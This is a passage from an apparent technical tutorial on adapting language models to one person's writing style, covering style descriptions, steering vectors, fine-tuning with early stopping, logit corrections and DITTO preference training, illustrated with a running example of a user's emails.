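Quoted evidence makes some lines in a profile easy to check. From one reviewer's earlier texts, the model predicted a distinctive sign-off exactly. From one researcher's abstracts, it predicted an average of 24 words per sentence, and the next abstract averaged 25.5. But people also departed from their profiles, like the researcher who unexpectedly wrote "we propose" and a Reddit user who gave suggestions in ordinary sentences when the profile predicted numbered lists.

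The lists of things to avoid deserve the most suspicion, because a quotation can prove that someone has used a phrase but not that they would avoid one.

### Lines that don't tell the model what to do

An accurate description can still be useless as an instruction. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, for example, GPT-4o noted that a participant had shortened a summary significantly. "Shortened" describes the difference between two particular texts. When the model writes a new summary, it no longer has the original draft to compare with, so a summary of any length could count as short.

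Methods that learn from edits are especially prone to this because they infer preferences from what changed. For example, one of CIPHER's descriptions included a "more direct, personal tone" without indicating how direct the earlier draft was. For Maya, a system might write any of the lines in the first column below.

| Line | Problem | Better line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya shortened the email | Gives a direction but no target | Stay under 60 words |
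| Clear, professional style | Describes what the model does anyway | Start with the main point and leave out the greeting |
| Uses dry humour | Doesn't specify when | Joke only with people she knows well |
| Jokes about spreadsheets | Fits only one email | Delete it |

Numbers make a line of the description usable, but a precise number can still be wrong, as "under 60 words" is for Maya. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a text's length against the median of five earlier texts by the same person and gives full marks to anything from 70% to 130% of that median. The median of Maya's four emails is 44.5 words, so her range would be 31 to 58. A 70-word email that she would happily send would score only about 0.6 out of 1, and so would her own 25-word note to Ana.

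### Deciding which lines to keep

Some corrections apply to only one text. If Maya changes the date of a meeting and deletes "Hi Tom" in the same edit, a system should leave out the greeting in later texts but not reuse the new date. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built SkillGrain to make this distinction. It splits a user's feedback into separate rules and keeps only those it predicts will apply to later tasks. The researchers trained it by rewarding both good texts and correct decisions about which rules to keep.

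SkillGrain was tested on five kinds of writing with three small models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights, using simulated feedback. Programs scored each text out of 100 for its length, its use of the first person, one other feature of the person's style, and whether it wrongly repeated details from earlier tasks. The models averaged 82 to 87 with SkillGrain and 70 to 77 without any written rules.

Most of that gain came from training the models to write better responses. Models trained only to do that averaged 80 to 85, and learning which rules to keep added about two points. Asking untrained models to split and sort the feedback in the same way didn't consistently help. Selecting rules seems to help a little, as does the final check in PROSE.

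With all three models, using a plain summary of the person's past writing scored 2.4 to 3.4 points lower than using no written rules. This fits PROSE's poor results with its smallest model. Small models may not describe style well enough for the description to help.

### Inferring a preference and following it

If an email has the wrong style, the description may be wrong, or the model may have failed to follow a correct one. On PLUME, wrong descriptions were a much bigger problem. Models given the true preferences scored 1.83 out of 2, so they followed written instructions almost perfectly. Most of PROSE's shortfall must therefore come from what it inferred. However, PLUME's preferences are deliberately conspicuous, and the prompt told models to emphasise them heavily. A preference for occasional dry jokes would be harder to follow, and the same prompt might lead a model to put a joke in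 every email to Tom.

Kim and Jurgens tested inference separately. They had models write texts from known style instructions, such as "use humor to engage", and then prompted an 8-billion-weight model to describe the style of each text. Its descriptions matched the true instructions less well than randomly chosen instructions did. The random instructions had the advantage of being in the right format, but the model still did worse when the prompt specified that format. Kim and Jurgens then trained a decoder to turn a numerical representation of a text's style into an instruction, and it recovered the true instructions much better. The same model's writing was also closer in style to people's real answers when it followed the decoder's instructions than when it imitated those answers directly.

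Following a known preference without putting it in words is also difficult. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, gave two small models PLUME's true preferences as steering vectors, so the models didn't have to infer them. To make a vector for a preference such as "use a formal tone", they averaged a model's internal activity over texts with that feature and subtracted the average over texts without it. As the model wrote, they added the vector v, scaled by α, to its activity h, giving h + αv. A larger α strengthens the feature but can make the text incoherent.

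The method worked well for formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and step-by-step structure, but poorly for rhyme, screenplays and the third person. Vectors that worked when the models answered short questions often had less effect when the models wrote emails or summaries. Combining preferences was even harder, because adding a second vector lowered the expression of each feature by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four vectors, one for each of a PLUME user's preferences, most versions of the method scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to +2.

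Qwen2.5 7B was one of the two models. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had also tested it with the true preferences stated in words, and it scored 1.75 for summaries and 1.95 for emails. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tuned their vectors further, and larger models might respond differently. But when someone can state a preference, a sentence in the prompt is much easier to use than a vector and, on this evidence, far more effective.

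### Reading and correcting the description

The round with Maya's emails ended with this description: "No greeting. Under 50 words. End with 'Cheers'. Don't apologise." She could correct it in under a minute by raising the limit to 80, deleting the last sentence and adding when to joke. Even better inference couldn't have found the 80-word limit, because none of her four emails comes close to that length. The main reason to write a description, even where examples alone produce equally good drafts, is that the user can make corrections like this.

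Little is known about how well people would do this. Both Gao and colleagues and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues present editable descriptions as an advantage, but neither tested people editing them. Checking a line should be easier than writing one, since people often recognise a preference they couldn't have stated. But people who edit drafts leave a lot of the model's wording in place, and they might do the same with a description. Maya, for example, could easily leave in "Don't apologise" because it sounds sensible, without thinking about the emails in which she would want to say sorry.

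A system could reduce this risk by showing each line of the description next to the emails that led to it and asking about the doubtful ones, with questions such as "You joked with Tom and Ana. Would you joke with a supplier?" It should also keep the list short, because Maya can quickly check PROSE's few hundred characters but probably won't read 28 entries with quotations.

A description is easier to move to another company's model than an adapter, but it may not work equally well there. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that sorting the components by length instead of keeping the model's order lowered scores by 11%. They take this as a sign that a description works best in the model's own words. If so, a new model might do better if it wrote its own description from the old one and the original emails.

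Corrections can also conflict with the examples. If Maya raises the limit to 80 words but leaves her four short emails in the prompt, the model may keep writing 45-word messages. Adding one longer email that she likes would make the examples consistent with the description.

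## Fine-tuning on the examples and knowing when to stop

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using Maya's emails instead of placing the emails in the prompt. With so few emails, the result depends heavily on how long training lasts.

### What the training rewards

In behavioural cloning on a text of m tokens, y₁ to yₘ, written for task x, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the person's tokens:

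L = −(1/m) Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

At each point, the model receives the task and the words Maya has written so far, and the loss is lower the more probable it makes her next word. Suppose that, for the first word of the email to the supplier, it gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6, "Hello" 0.2 and "We" 0.05. Maya wrote "We", so the loss for that word is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. The training signal for each possible word is 1 if she wrote it and 0 if she didn't, minus the model's probability. That gives +0.95 for "We", −0.6 for "Dear" and −0.2 for "Hello". A training step adjusts the weights to raise the score for "We" and lower the others, and the signal shrinks as the probability of "We" approaches 1.

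The loss weights every token equally, whether it reflects a habit of Maya's, such as "We", or a fact about one email, such as "folding chairs". If the task says only "ask a supplier for a price", it doesn't mention the 40 folding chairs, and the model can make those words more probable only by memorising them. If the task lists the facts, the model can take them from there, and more of the remaining loss comes from how Maya phrases things.

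### Why an adapter memorises

An adapter has plenty of room to memorise a few short examples. Seven emails of the length Maya writes contain about 300 words, while an adapter can add over 100,000 adjustable numbers to a single weight matrix, and most adapters modify many matrices.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer one explanation for why training on so little text can be useful. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use. They supported this by turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. Maya has far fewer, but the same reasoning applies because the model can already write a short email without a greeting, and training only has to make it do so more often.

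A model fine-tuned on Maya's emails tends to learn their shared habits first. "Cheers" ends every email, so every email moves the weights toward producing it, while "dentist" appears in only one. Once "Cheers" has a probability of 0.95, it contributes 0.05 to the loss, while "dentist" contributes 6.9 if its probability is still 0.001. Most of the possible reduction in loss then comes from words particular to one email, so the model learns those. It may then mention a dentist in an email that cancels something for another reason.

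Varied examples help because they are less likely to share an accidental feature. Zhou and colleagues found that a small model trained on 2,000 answers to varied questions from Stack Exchange gave more helpful responses than one trained on 2,000 how-to articles from wikiHow. The two sources differ in other ways too, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

### Early stopping in a linear model

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data completely, so that it does better on new data. Early stopping is one form. A linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, shows exactly what early stopping does.

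Gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero and repeatedly changes them to reduce the squared error. The features can be combined into separate directions, each with a strength λ that measures how prominent it is in the examples. With a step size of η, every step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap between the current weight in that direction and the one that fits the examples best. After t steps, (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the gap remains, so the model has learned a fraction

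1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

For η = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps | Strong direction (λ = 1) | Weak direction (λ = 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 41% | 2% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 22% |
| 200 | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% |

Stopping after 20 steps keeps most of the strong direction and little of the weak one, which is useful because estimates in weak directions are noisier. The noise in a direction is proportional to the square of the fraction learned, divided by λ. Learning both directions fully would therefore add 20 times as much noise from the weak direction as from the strong one. At 20 steps, the weak direction adds less noise than the strong one, 0.18 against 0.77 on the same scale. But if the weak direction reflects something real, the model has missed 90% of it.

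In Maya's case, ending with "Cheers" resembles a strong direction and mentioning a dentist resembles a weak one. Her jokes appear in only two of the four emails, so they fall in between, and training that stops early may miss them. Early stopping also can't remove a coincidence that all the examples share. Every email names a day, and the model will learn to name one about as quickly as it learns to end with "Cheers".

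*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression, which trains to the end but adds a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression learns a fraction λ/(λ + penalty) of each direction. The paper sets the penalty to 1/(ηt), which is 0.5 for 20 steps of size 0.1. Ridge regression then learns 67% of the strong direction and 9% of the weak one, so it also favours the strong direction, but less sharply than early stopping does.

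For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge regression. When each method uses its best setting and the error is averaged over possible true weights, the bound falls to 1.22 times. In one of their simulations, the best results from the two methods differed by 0.4%. Stopping early therefore works much like a penalty for moving far from the starting point, which in fine-tuning is a pretrained model that can already write emails.

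These results are only a guide for language models, whose outputs aren't linear in their weights. The loss is also different, and its strong and weak directions change during training. Most fine-tuning uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight and can speed up learning in directions that plain gradient descent would learn slowly. The formula still explains why a model tends to learn shared habits first, but Maya can't use it to choose an exact stopping point, such as 20 steps.

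### Choosing a stopping rule

The simplest rule is to fix the number of steps in advance. This needs no extra texts, but a number that works in one setup is a poor guide to another. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* used two steps on eight examples. For its fine-tuning baseline, *Weightless Fine-Tuning* made 40 passes over up to 50 texts per author, but updated the weights only once every 32 texts, which came to about 60 steps. Its learning rate, which plays the role of η, was 0.001, more than 30 times the rate that Shaikh and colleagues used. In the linear model, with small steps, the result depends roughly on the product ηt, so a step count is of little use without the learning rate.

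A second option is the standard rule in machine learning, which is to keep a few of the person's texts out of training and stop when the loss on them begins to rise. This detects memorisation directly, because making "folding chairs" more probable won't lower the loss on an email about something else. It also takes almost no computation.

Someone can instead save copies of the adapter during training, called checkpoints, use each one to generate drafts for the same tasks, and keep the one that produces the best drafts. This tests the quality of the drafts, which is what Maya cares about, but it takes more effort. If a language model judges the drafts, that model's biases will affect the choice.

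In the first stage of DITTO, before the model trains against its own drafts, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned it until the training loss on a batch of examples approached 1.00. They don't give the unit. If it is the usual one, nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the person's tokens is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The individual probabilities can vary a lot, since half the tokens at 0.9 and half at 0.15 would also give a loss of 1.00.

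The threshold doesn't require any held-out texts, but the right value depends on the writer and the model. Some people write so predictably that the loss would be close to 1.00 before the model had learned anything about them. For someone who writes unusually, the loss might only reach 1.00 after the model had memorised whole sentences. Shaikh and colleagues wanted to avoid fitting the examples completely before the next stage. A rough threshold is enough for that, but it's riskier when fine-tuning is the only stage.

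### When held-out loss and quality disagree

The best time to stop training can be quite different depending on whether it is judged by held-out loss or by the quality of the drafts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by contractors. Held-out loss got worse after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both people's ratings and the scores from a model trained to predict those ratings. The researchers trained for 16 passes and used that model's scores to choose a checkpoint.

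Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, didn't correlate with response quality when they trained LIMA. They therefore trained for 15 passes over the data and chose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, using 50 held-out prompts.

More recent studies have found the same pattern in reasoning models. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), accuracy on mathematics and coding rose until the fifth or sixth pass. The paper suggests that some overfitting may help because of *exposure bias*, meaning that a model always continues from correct text in training but has to continue from its own text in use.

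Another likely reason is that the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives each of ten held-out tokens a probability of 0.4, for an average loss of 0.92. After more training, it gives nine of them 0.9 and the tenth 0.00001. The average loss rises to 1.25, but the model's drafts could easily be better, because it now strongly favours the right token nine times out of ten.

Better drafts aren't necessarily more personal, though. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) reports that human raters judged models' open-ended writing to be better after the models were deliberately overfitted to a very small set of texts. It found no correlation between the choice of training texts and the models' ability to write. Training on the same texts in a different order changed 30% of the models' top predictions for the next word. Someone who gets livelier drafts after long fine-tuning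 might therefore credit the personal examples when almost any others would have had the same effect. A fair check is to train a second adapter on another person's emails for just as long.

Overfitting also matters if more training will follow. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeated passes kept improving a model's performance after fine-tuning while raising its held-out loss. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. *EvoLM* (2025) trained a small model for 1 to 32 passes over 100,000 examples. Scores on familiar kinds of problem levelled off at around eight passes, and heavily trained models had less to gain from reinforcement learning. Both studies support stopping the initial fine-tuning before the drafts look their best, although neither involved personal style or DITTO's kind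 of further training.

None of these studies tested anything like seven emails from one person. Memorising one of 1,000 varied examples does limited damage, but a model trained on seven could keep repeating a single memorised sentence. For Maya, a rising held-out loss is a reason to look at the drafts, and she should decide whether to stop training based on what she reads.

### A recipe for ten texts

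Shaikh and colleagues trained on seven texts per author, kept two or three for validation, and kept others for the final test. Their fine-tuning settings are a reasonable place to start.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | What the model can do before training |
| Adapter rank (r) | 16 | The size of the adapter |
| Alpha | 32 | How strongly the adapter affects the model |
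| Batch size | 4 | Texts used for each update |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | The size of each update |
| Schedule | Cosine, with 10% warm-up | How the learning rate rises and then falls |
| Stopping point | Training loss near 1.00 | When to end this stage |

The researchers also tried fine-tuning all the model's weights for a few authors and saw no significant difference from using an adapter. A version of Mistral without instruction training worked badly, as it had with prompting.

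The settings rest on rather little evidence. Shaikh and colleagues chose them by trying random combinations on one author from each of their two collections, then used them for all the other authors. Both searches led to the same fine-tuning settings, which is mildly reassuring. A newer model may need a different learning rate.

With ten of her own emails, Maya could proceed as follows.

1. Choose seven emails for training and three for validation. Both groups should include friends and strangers, and no validation email should be about the same matter as a training email.
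2. Write a task for each email, with the facts but nothing about style, as in the test with ten texts. A task that says "no greeting" would teach the model to leave out greetings only on request.
3. Train with the settings above and save a checkpoint after every second pass. With seven texts and a batch size of four, each pass takes two updates.
4. For each checkpoint, record the loss on the three validation emails and generate two or three drafts for each of their tasks.
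5. Rule out checkpoints whose drafts contain names, facts or distinctive phrases from the training emails. Among the rest, choose the one whose drafts need the least editing. If two seem equally good, take the earlier one.

The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end of the planned run, so the first ten passes of a 30-pass plan train the model more than a complete ten-pass plan. Shaikh and colleagues considered plans of 10 to 30 passes, so Maya could plan for 20 and stop when the drafts are good.

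Suppose one of the validation emails asks a landlord to repair a boiler. The results might look like this (all the figures and drafts are invented):

| Passes | Training loss | Validation loss | Draft to the landlord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | Dear Mr Hill, I hope you are well. I am writing to inform you… |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | Dear Mr Hill, The boiler stopped working on Monday… |
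| 10 | 1.0 | 2.1 | The boiler stopped working on Monday. Could you send someone… |
| 14 | 0.5 | 2.2 | The boiler stopped working on Monday. The hall has no lift… |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.9 | We need a boiler for a public meeting on 12 March… |

The validation loss shows that 20 passes are too many, but it is nearly the same after 4, 10 and 14. The drafts differ more clearly. After 4 passes the greeting is still there, and after 14 the draft mentions the lift from Maya's email about chairs.

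Three emails give a noisy signal because the loss depends heavily on what each one is about. Suppose the later of two checkpoints has a true average loss 0.05 lower than the earlier one, but the difference varies between emails with a standard deviation of 0.2. With three emails, the wrong checkpoint would have the lower loss about 33% of the time, compared with about 4% for 50 emails, the number of prompts that Zhou and colleagues used. Choosing the lowest loss among ten checkpoints is even less reliable, since the lowest is often due to chance.

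Fine-tuning on seven texts took Shaikh and colleagues only about two minutes, so Maya can reduce the noise by repeating the process with different emails held out. She could then train on all ten for the number of passes that worked best on average. She would again need fresh emails for a final test.

### Losing other abilities

Training on a narrow set of texts can damage unrelated abilities. After the full DITTO procedure, some of Shaikh and colleagues' models refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers tested one author's model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the share it solved on the first attempt fell from 31% to 13%.

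An adapter makes this easy to fix because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model exactly. Shaikh and colleagues automated the switch by showing the general model the author's examples and a new task, and asking it whether the task needed the specialised model. With this switch, performance on HumanEval returned to 31%.

Programming problems look nothing like personal emails, so this was an easy test of the switch. Tasks that need both the style and the lost ability are harder, because the switch can only choose one of the two models. For an email to Tom that explains an error in a spreadsheet formula, for example, the general model could work out the explanation and the personalised model could then write the email from it. For ordinary use, an email program could turn the adapter on when Maya is writing an email and off otherwise.

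### Starting closer to the task

Early stopping keeps a model near its starting point, so a better starting point should leave it less to learn. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses this idea to personalise a model with a single pass through ten items from a person's history.

PRISP begins with a short description of the task, such as writing headlines. A separate network called a hypernetwork takes this description as input and produces a complete adapter, BA, in one step. PRISP then inserts a small r × r matrix C between B and A, so the change to the weights becomes BCA. C starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the adapter's effect unchanged. Training on the person's items adjusts B and C but keeps A fixed. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training adjusts 65,792 numbers, about half as many as in an ordinary adapter.

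Park and colleagues tested PRISP with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on six tasks from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. PRISP had the best average score of the eight methods they compared, 0.378, against 0.355 for OPPU, which trains a separate adapter for each person. But PRISP's lead came from classifying items and predicting ratings. On the three writing tasks (headlines, paper titles and rewritten tweets), its word-overlap scores averaged 0.307, below both OPPU's 0.318 and the 0.313 of a model with no personalisation.

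The comparison is somewhat unfair to PRISP, because the other methods also learned from 50 examples by other people, and word overlap is a poor measure of style. Even so, the results provide no evidence that PRISP would help with Maya's emails. A single pass over ten items limits memorisation, but it may end before the model has learned much about how someone writes.

### Correcting the predictions without changing the weights

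*Weightless Fine-Tuning* presents a method, logit-space transport, meant to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights. It adjusts the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit for "We" multiplies its odds relative to any other word by e², or about 7.4. If someone could calculate how fine-tuning would change the logits for a new email, they could add those changes directly.

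1. At each position s in the person's texts, calculate the residual rₛ, which is the gap between what the person wrote and what the model predicted. This is the signal behind the +0.95 for "We" and −0.6 for "Dear".
2. Estimate how a correction at that position should affect the new text. To do this, run the model ten times on both texts, each time with a different random set of its internal connections switched off. If the logits at the two places tend to move together, they depend on the same parts of the network, and training on one would also have changed the other.
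3. Summarise this relationship as a matrix M and add η Σ Mrₛ to the logits for the new text, where the sum covers all positions in the person's texts.
4. In practice, repeat the correction over 400 virtual steps, recalculating the residuals each time.

M is fitted by ridge regression, with a penalty that suppresses relationships the ten runs can't estimate reliably. The paper compares this to early stopping. For one author, it also compares one step of the method with one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Across the ten words the method raised most, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.875, where 1 means the same direction.

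The researchers tested the method on the same three LaMP writing tasks, with 50 authors for each. With Qwen3-8B, its average ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, was 0.335, compared with 0.321 for fine-tuning and 0.271 for putting five examples in the prompt. Replacing M with a matrix that passed the residuals on unchanged cut the score to 0.277, so estimating how corrections carry over matters. Two annotators judging style preferred the method's output to fine-tuning's in an average of 31 out of 50 comparisons. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time, so this is stronger evidence that the method is about as good as fine-tuning than that it is better.

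The method matched fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation, but that figure covers only the learning. To write a new text, the method runs the model ten times for each token. That could suit someone who needs a few emails a week, but a service writing thousands of texts for the same person would probably use less computation if it trained an adapter once. The method also stores a set of correction coefficients for each author, which is at least 1.5 million numbers with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

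Because the weights never change, the model can't lose its ability to program. If Maya changes her examples, she has to recalculate the corrections but not retrain the model. However, she would need to run the model herself, since commercial services don't normally let users switch off random connections or adjust every logit. The method may also need more text than she has. With a quarter of each author's texts, the average score fell from 0.335 to 0.288.

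### Training on everything an author has written

The most striking imitations from fine-tuning have required far more text than a few examples. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work.

They divided the books into self-contained excerpts of 250 to 650 words. Keeping the excerpts short reduced the risk that the model would learn the plot of a particular story. GPT-4o then described the content of each excerpt, including who was in it and whether the narration was in the first or third person. The model was trained to write an excerpt with that content in the author's voice, with the original excerpt as the target answer. Working backwards from a text to its task is called *instruction back-translation*. Maya could use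 it for old emails whose tasks she never wrote down.

For comparison, graduate students from leading creative-writing programmes imitated the same authors. When the models had only a prompt with 20 excerpts and a description of the style, expert readers preferred the students' imitations by a factor of about six. After fine-tuning, the same readers were expected to choose the model's version as closer to the author's style 74% of the time. An AI detector identified 97% of the texts from the prompted models as AI-generated, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

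The prompted condition included 50 authors and three models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Matching results by author gives a fairer comparison, in which the share of readers who chose the model's version for style rose by a median of 34 percentage points. But each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the result for any single author could be largely due to chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked the outputs for copied passages and found none.

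Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Authors with more text didn't get better imitations, but the comparison only included large collections, so it doesn't show that a small sample would have done just as well. The lowest cost for an author was $25, which at the study's prices implies almost 900,000 tokens of training text, about 2,000 times as much as seven emails like Maya's.

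## Training against the model's own drafts

Fine-tuning uses only what Maya wrote, while DITTO (Shaikh et al., 2024) also uses the model's own drafts for the same tasks. It assumes that Maya's email is better than any draft the model produces, so each draft can be paired with her email to give one comparison. A few emails can therefore yield hundreds of comparisons without Maya having to label any.

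### What the comparisons add

The comparisons all come from the same few emails, so they contain no new information from Maya, but they do add information about the model's own habits. Suppose the model writes ten drafts of the email to the chair supplier. Nine open with a greeting, and all ten mention 12 March. Maya's email has the date but no greeting. Training makes her email more probable and the drafts less probable. The date appears in both her email and the drafts, so its effects roughly cancel, but the greeting appears only in the drafts, so it becomes less probable.

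The drafts also give a rough idea of which habits are common, although they reflect the model's habits and not other people's. This helps when the person's examples share a feature by coincidence, such as naming a day. Fine-tuning alone would teach the model to name days, but if the drafts name days too, the comparisons give it little reason to learn the habit.

Drafts can also show that the model has taken a rule too far. If brief fine-tuning leads the model to joke with the supplier, DITTO ranks that draft below Maya's email, which has no joke. But it also ranks a draft with an exclamation mark below her email, whether or not she dislikes exclamation marks. In effect, DITTO treats everything missing from her email as something she doesn't want, including phrases she would have been happy to use.

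### One run of DITTO

With Shaikh and colleagues' settings, a run has five steps.

1. Fine-tune an adapter briefly on the examples, stopping before the model fits them completely. Keep a fixed copy of the result as the reference model.
2. Have the current model write ten drafts for each example's task.
3. Rank the texts for each task. The person's text comes first, followed by the newest drafts, then the drafts from each earlier round.
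4. Take ten training steps with DPO, using about 24 comparisons in each. Of these, 70% set the person's text against a new draft, 20% set it against a draft from an earlier round, and 10% set a later draft against an earlier one.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model. Stop after 40 training steps, which makes four rounds.

Generating ten drafts per example in each of four rounds gives 280 drafts for seven examples. Each draft can be paired with the person's text as the less preferred of the two. Drafts of the same example from different rounds can also be paired with each other. There are six ways to choose two of the four rounds and 100 pairs of drafts for each choice, so the seven examples provide another 4,200 comparisons. Training uses about 960 comparisons in total, some of them more than once.

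Training includes older drafts to limit overfitting. Using only the newest ones would lower the probability of the model's latest mistakes but do nothing about earlier ones. Without comparisons between drafts, a draft that nearly matches Maya's style would be treated the same as one that sounds nothing like her, because both would lose to her email. Ranking later drafts above earlier ones partly rewards the model for partial improvement.

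A run on seven examples took about 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for fine-tuning alone. Writing the drafts was a bottleneck, and faster text-generation software would speed it up.

### Where the loss comes from

DPO's loss follows from a common way of stating the goal of training. The model π should write texts with a high reward r(x, y), which here means texts that suit the person, without moving too far from the reference model π_ref. The quantity to maximise is

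J(π) = E[r(x, y) − α log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where E is the average over tasks and over the texts that π writes for them. The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and α sets the penalty for that difference. The best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same formula that explained the default style, with 1/α in place of β and one person's reward in place of the raters'.

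Nobody knows Maya's reward function, but the formula can be solved for it:

r(x, y) = α log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α log Z(x).

Any model therefore implies a reward, which is higher for texts that the model has made more probable than the reference did. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, turns rewards into preferences. It sets the probability that someone prefers text y_w to text y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both texts are for the same task, so Z(x), which would be impractical to calculate, cancels out. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

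L = −log σ(α [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]).

Ordinary DPO applies this loss to a fixed set of labelled pairs, while DITTO generates new pairs as the model changes. Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO as a form of imitation learning that alternates between finding a reward that separates the person's texts from the model's and finding the model that does best on that reward. Substituting the formula for r combines these two steps into the single loss above.

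At the start of this stage, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the log-ratio later reaches +20 for Maya's email and −10 for a draft. With α = 0.05, the margin is 0.05 × (20 + 10) = 1.5. This margin corresponds to an 82% probability that her email is the better one, and the loss is about 0.20. A log-ratio of +20 means that her email has become 485 million times as probable, but for an email of 60 tokens this is an average factor of only 1.4 per token.

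A pair's effect on the weights depends on 1 − σ(margin), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18 for this pair. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet rank clearly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −10 and −40 would also give 0.20, even though Maya's email would have become less probable. A falling loss alone therefore doesn't show that the model is writing more like her, and someone still has to read the drafts.

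### Assumptions behind the ranking

DITTO assumes that Maya's own text is better than any of the model's drafts, which magnifies the damage from an email she typed in a hurry. Each example is preferred over all 40 drafts for its task, so training can reinforce a mistake in one email 40 times.

Even if Maya's emails are better than the drafts on average, some drafts will be better than some emails. Suppose the quality of each follows a bell curve with the same spread, and the average for Maya's emails is one standard deviation higher. A randomly chosen draft would then be better than a randomly chosen email about 24% of the time, and DITTO would label all of those pairs the wrong way round. Shaikh and colleagues reply that ranking whole sets of texts has worked before and that it suits the Bradley–Terry model, which allows the weaker text to be preferred some of the time. They also use Jensen's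 inequality to show that the average loss over single pairs is never lower than the loss calculated from average rewards, so reducing the first lowers the upper limit on the second. This justifies the method as an approximation, but it doesn't correct the wrong labels, and with seven examples the errors have little chance to average out.

The ranking also assumes that every round improves the model, which Shaikh and colleagues observed as a tendency but don't guarantee. In their tests, the win rate fell by 3.4% in the second round, then rose to 31.5% above its first-round level by the fourth. In such a run, most comparisons that rank second-round drafts above first-round ones are backwards, but they make up at most a tenth of the mix, which limits the harm.

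### Doing better than the examples

A model that fits the examples perfectly only reproduces the person's writing. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can in principle do better, meaning that its texts would have a higher average reward than the examples. This is guaranteed if

J(π*) − R_E > α KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − α KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref),

where R_E is the average reward of the examples and π̂ is the model that DITTO produces. The left side is the room for improvement, or how far the best possible model's score, after the penalty, exceeds the examples' reward. The right side is negative if π̂ is closer to the best possible model than to the reference. Since α is small, the condition depends mostly on the room for improvement.

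This conflicts with the reason for ranking the person's texts first. If Maya's emails had the highest possible reward, no text could score higher. The guarantee applies only if her emails are better than the drafts but worse than what she would most like to send, as they might be if she wrote them when tired.

The proof adapts a result from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). Their theorem also requires a demonstrator well short of the best performance, a small error in the learned reward, and a policy close to the best one. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, adds increasing noise to the clone, and ranks less noisy attempts above noisier ones. DITTO's earlier rounds play a similar role to the noisier clones. D-REX outperformed its demonstrators in simulated robot tasks and Atari games,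 but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex settings.

Brown and colleagues also show why rankings are useful. If each comparison ruled out a random half of the remaining possible rewards, about seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of them. They acknowledge that such random comparisons aren't available in practice. DITTO's 280 comparisons with the person's texts are especially far from random, because the preferred text is always one of the same seven.

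Games have scores, so a researcher can see when a system beats its demonstrator. DITTO's tests with existing authors measure how closely a text resembles the author's own writing, so they can't detect whether the text improves on that writing.

### Which parts of DITTO matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and compared the results on emails and blog posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

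| Version | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full DITTO | 70.1 |
| No comparisons between drafts | 68.1 |
| No comparisons with earlier rounds' drafts | 63.6 |
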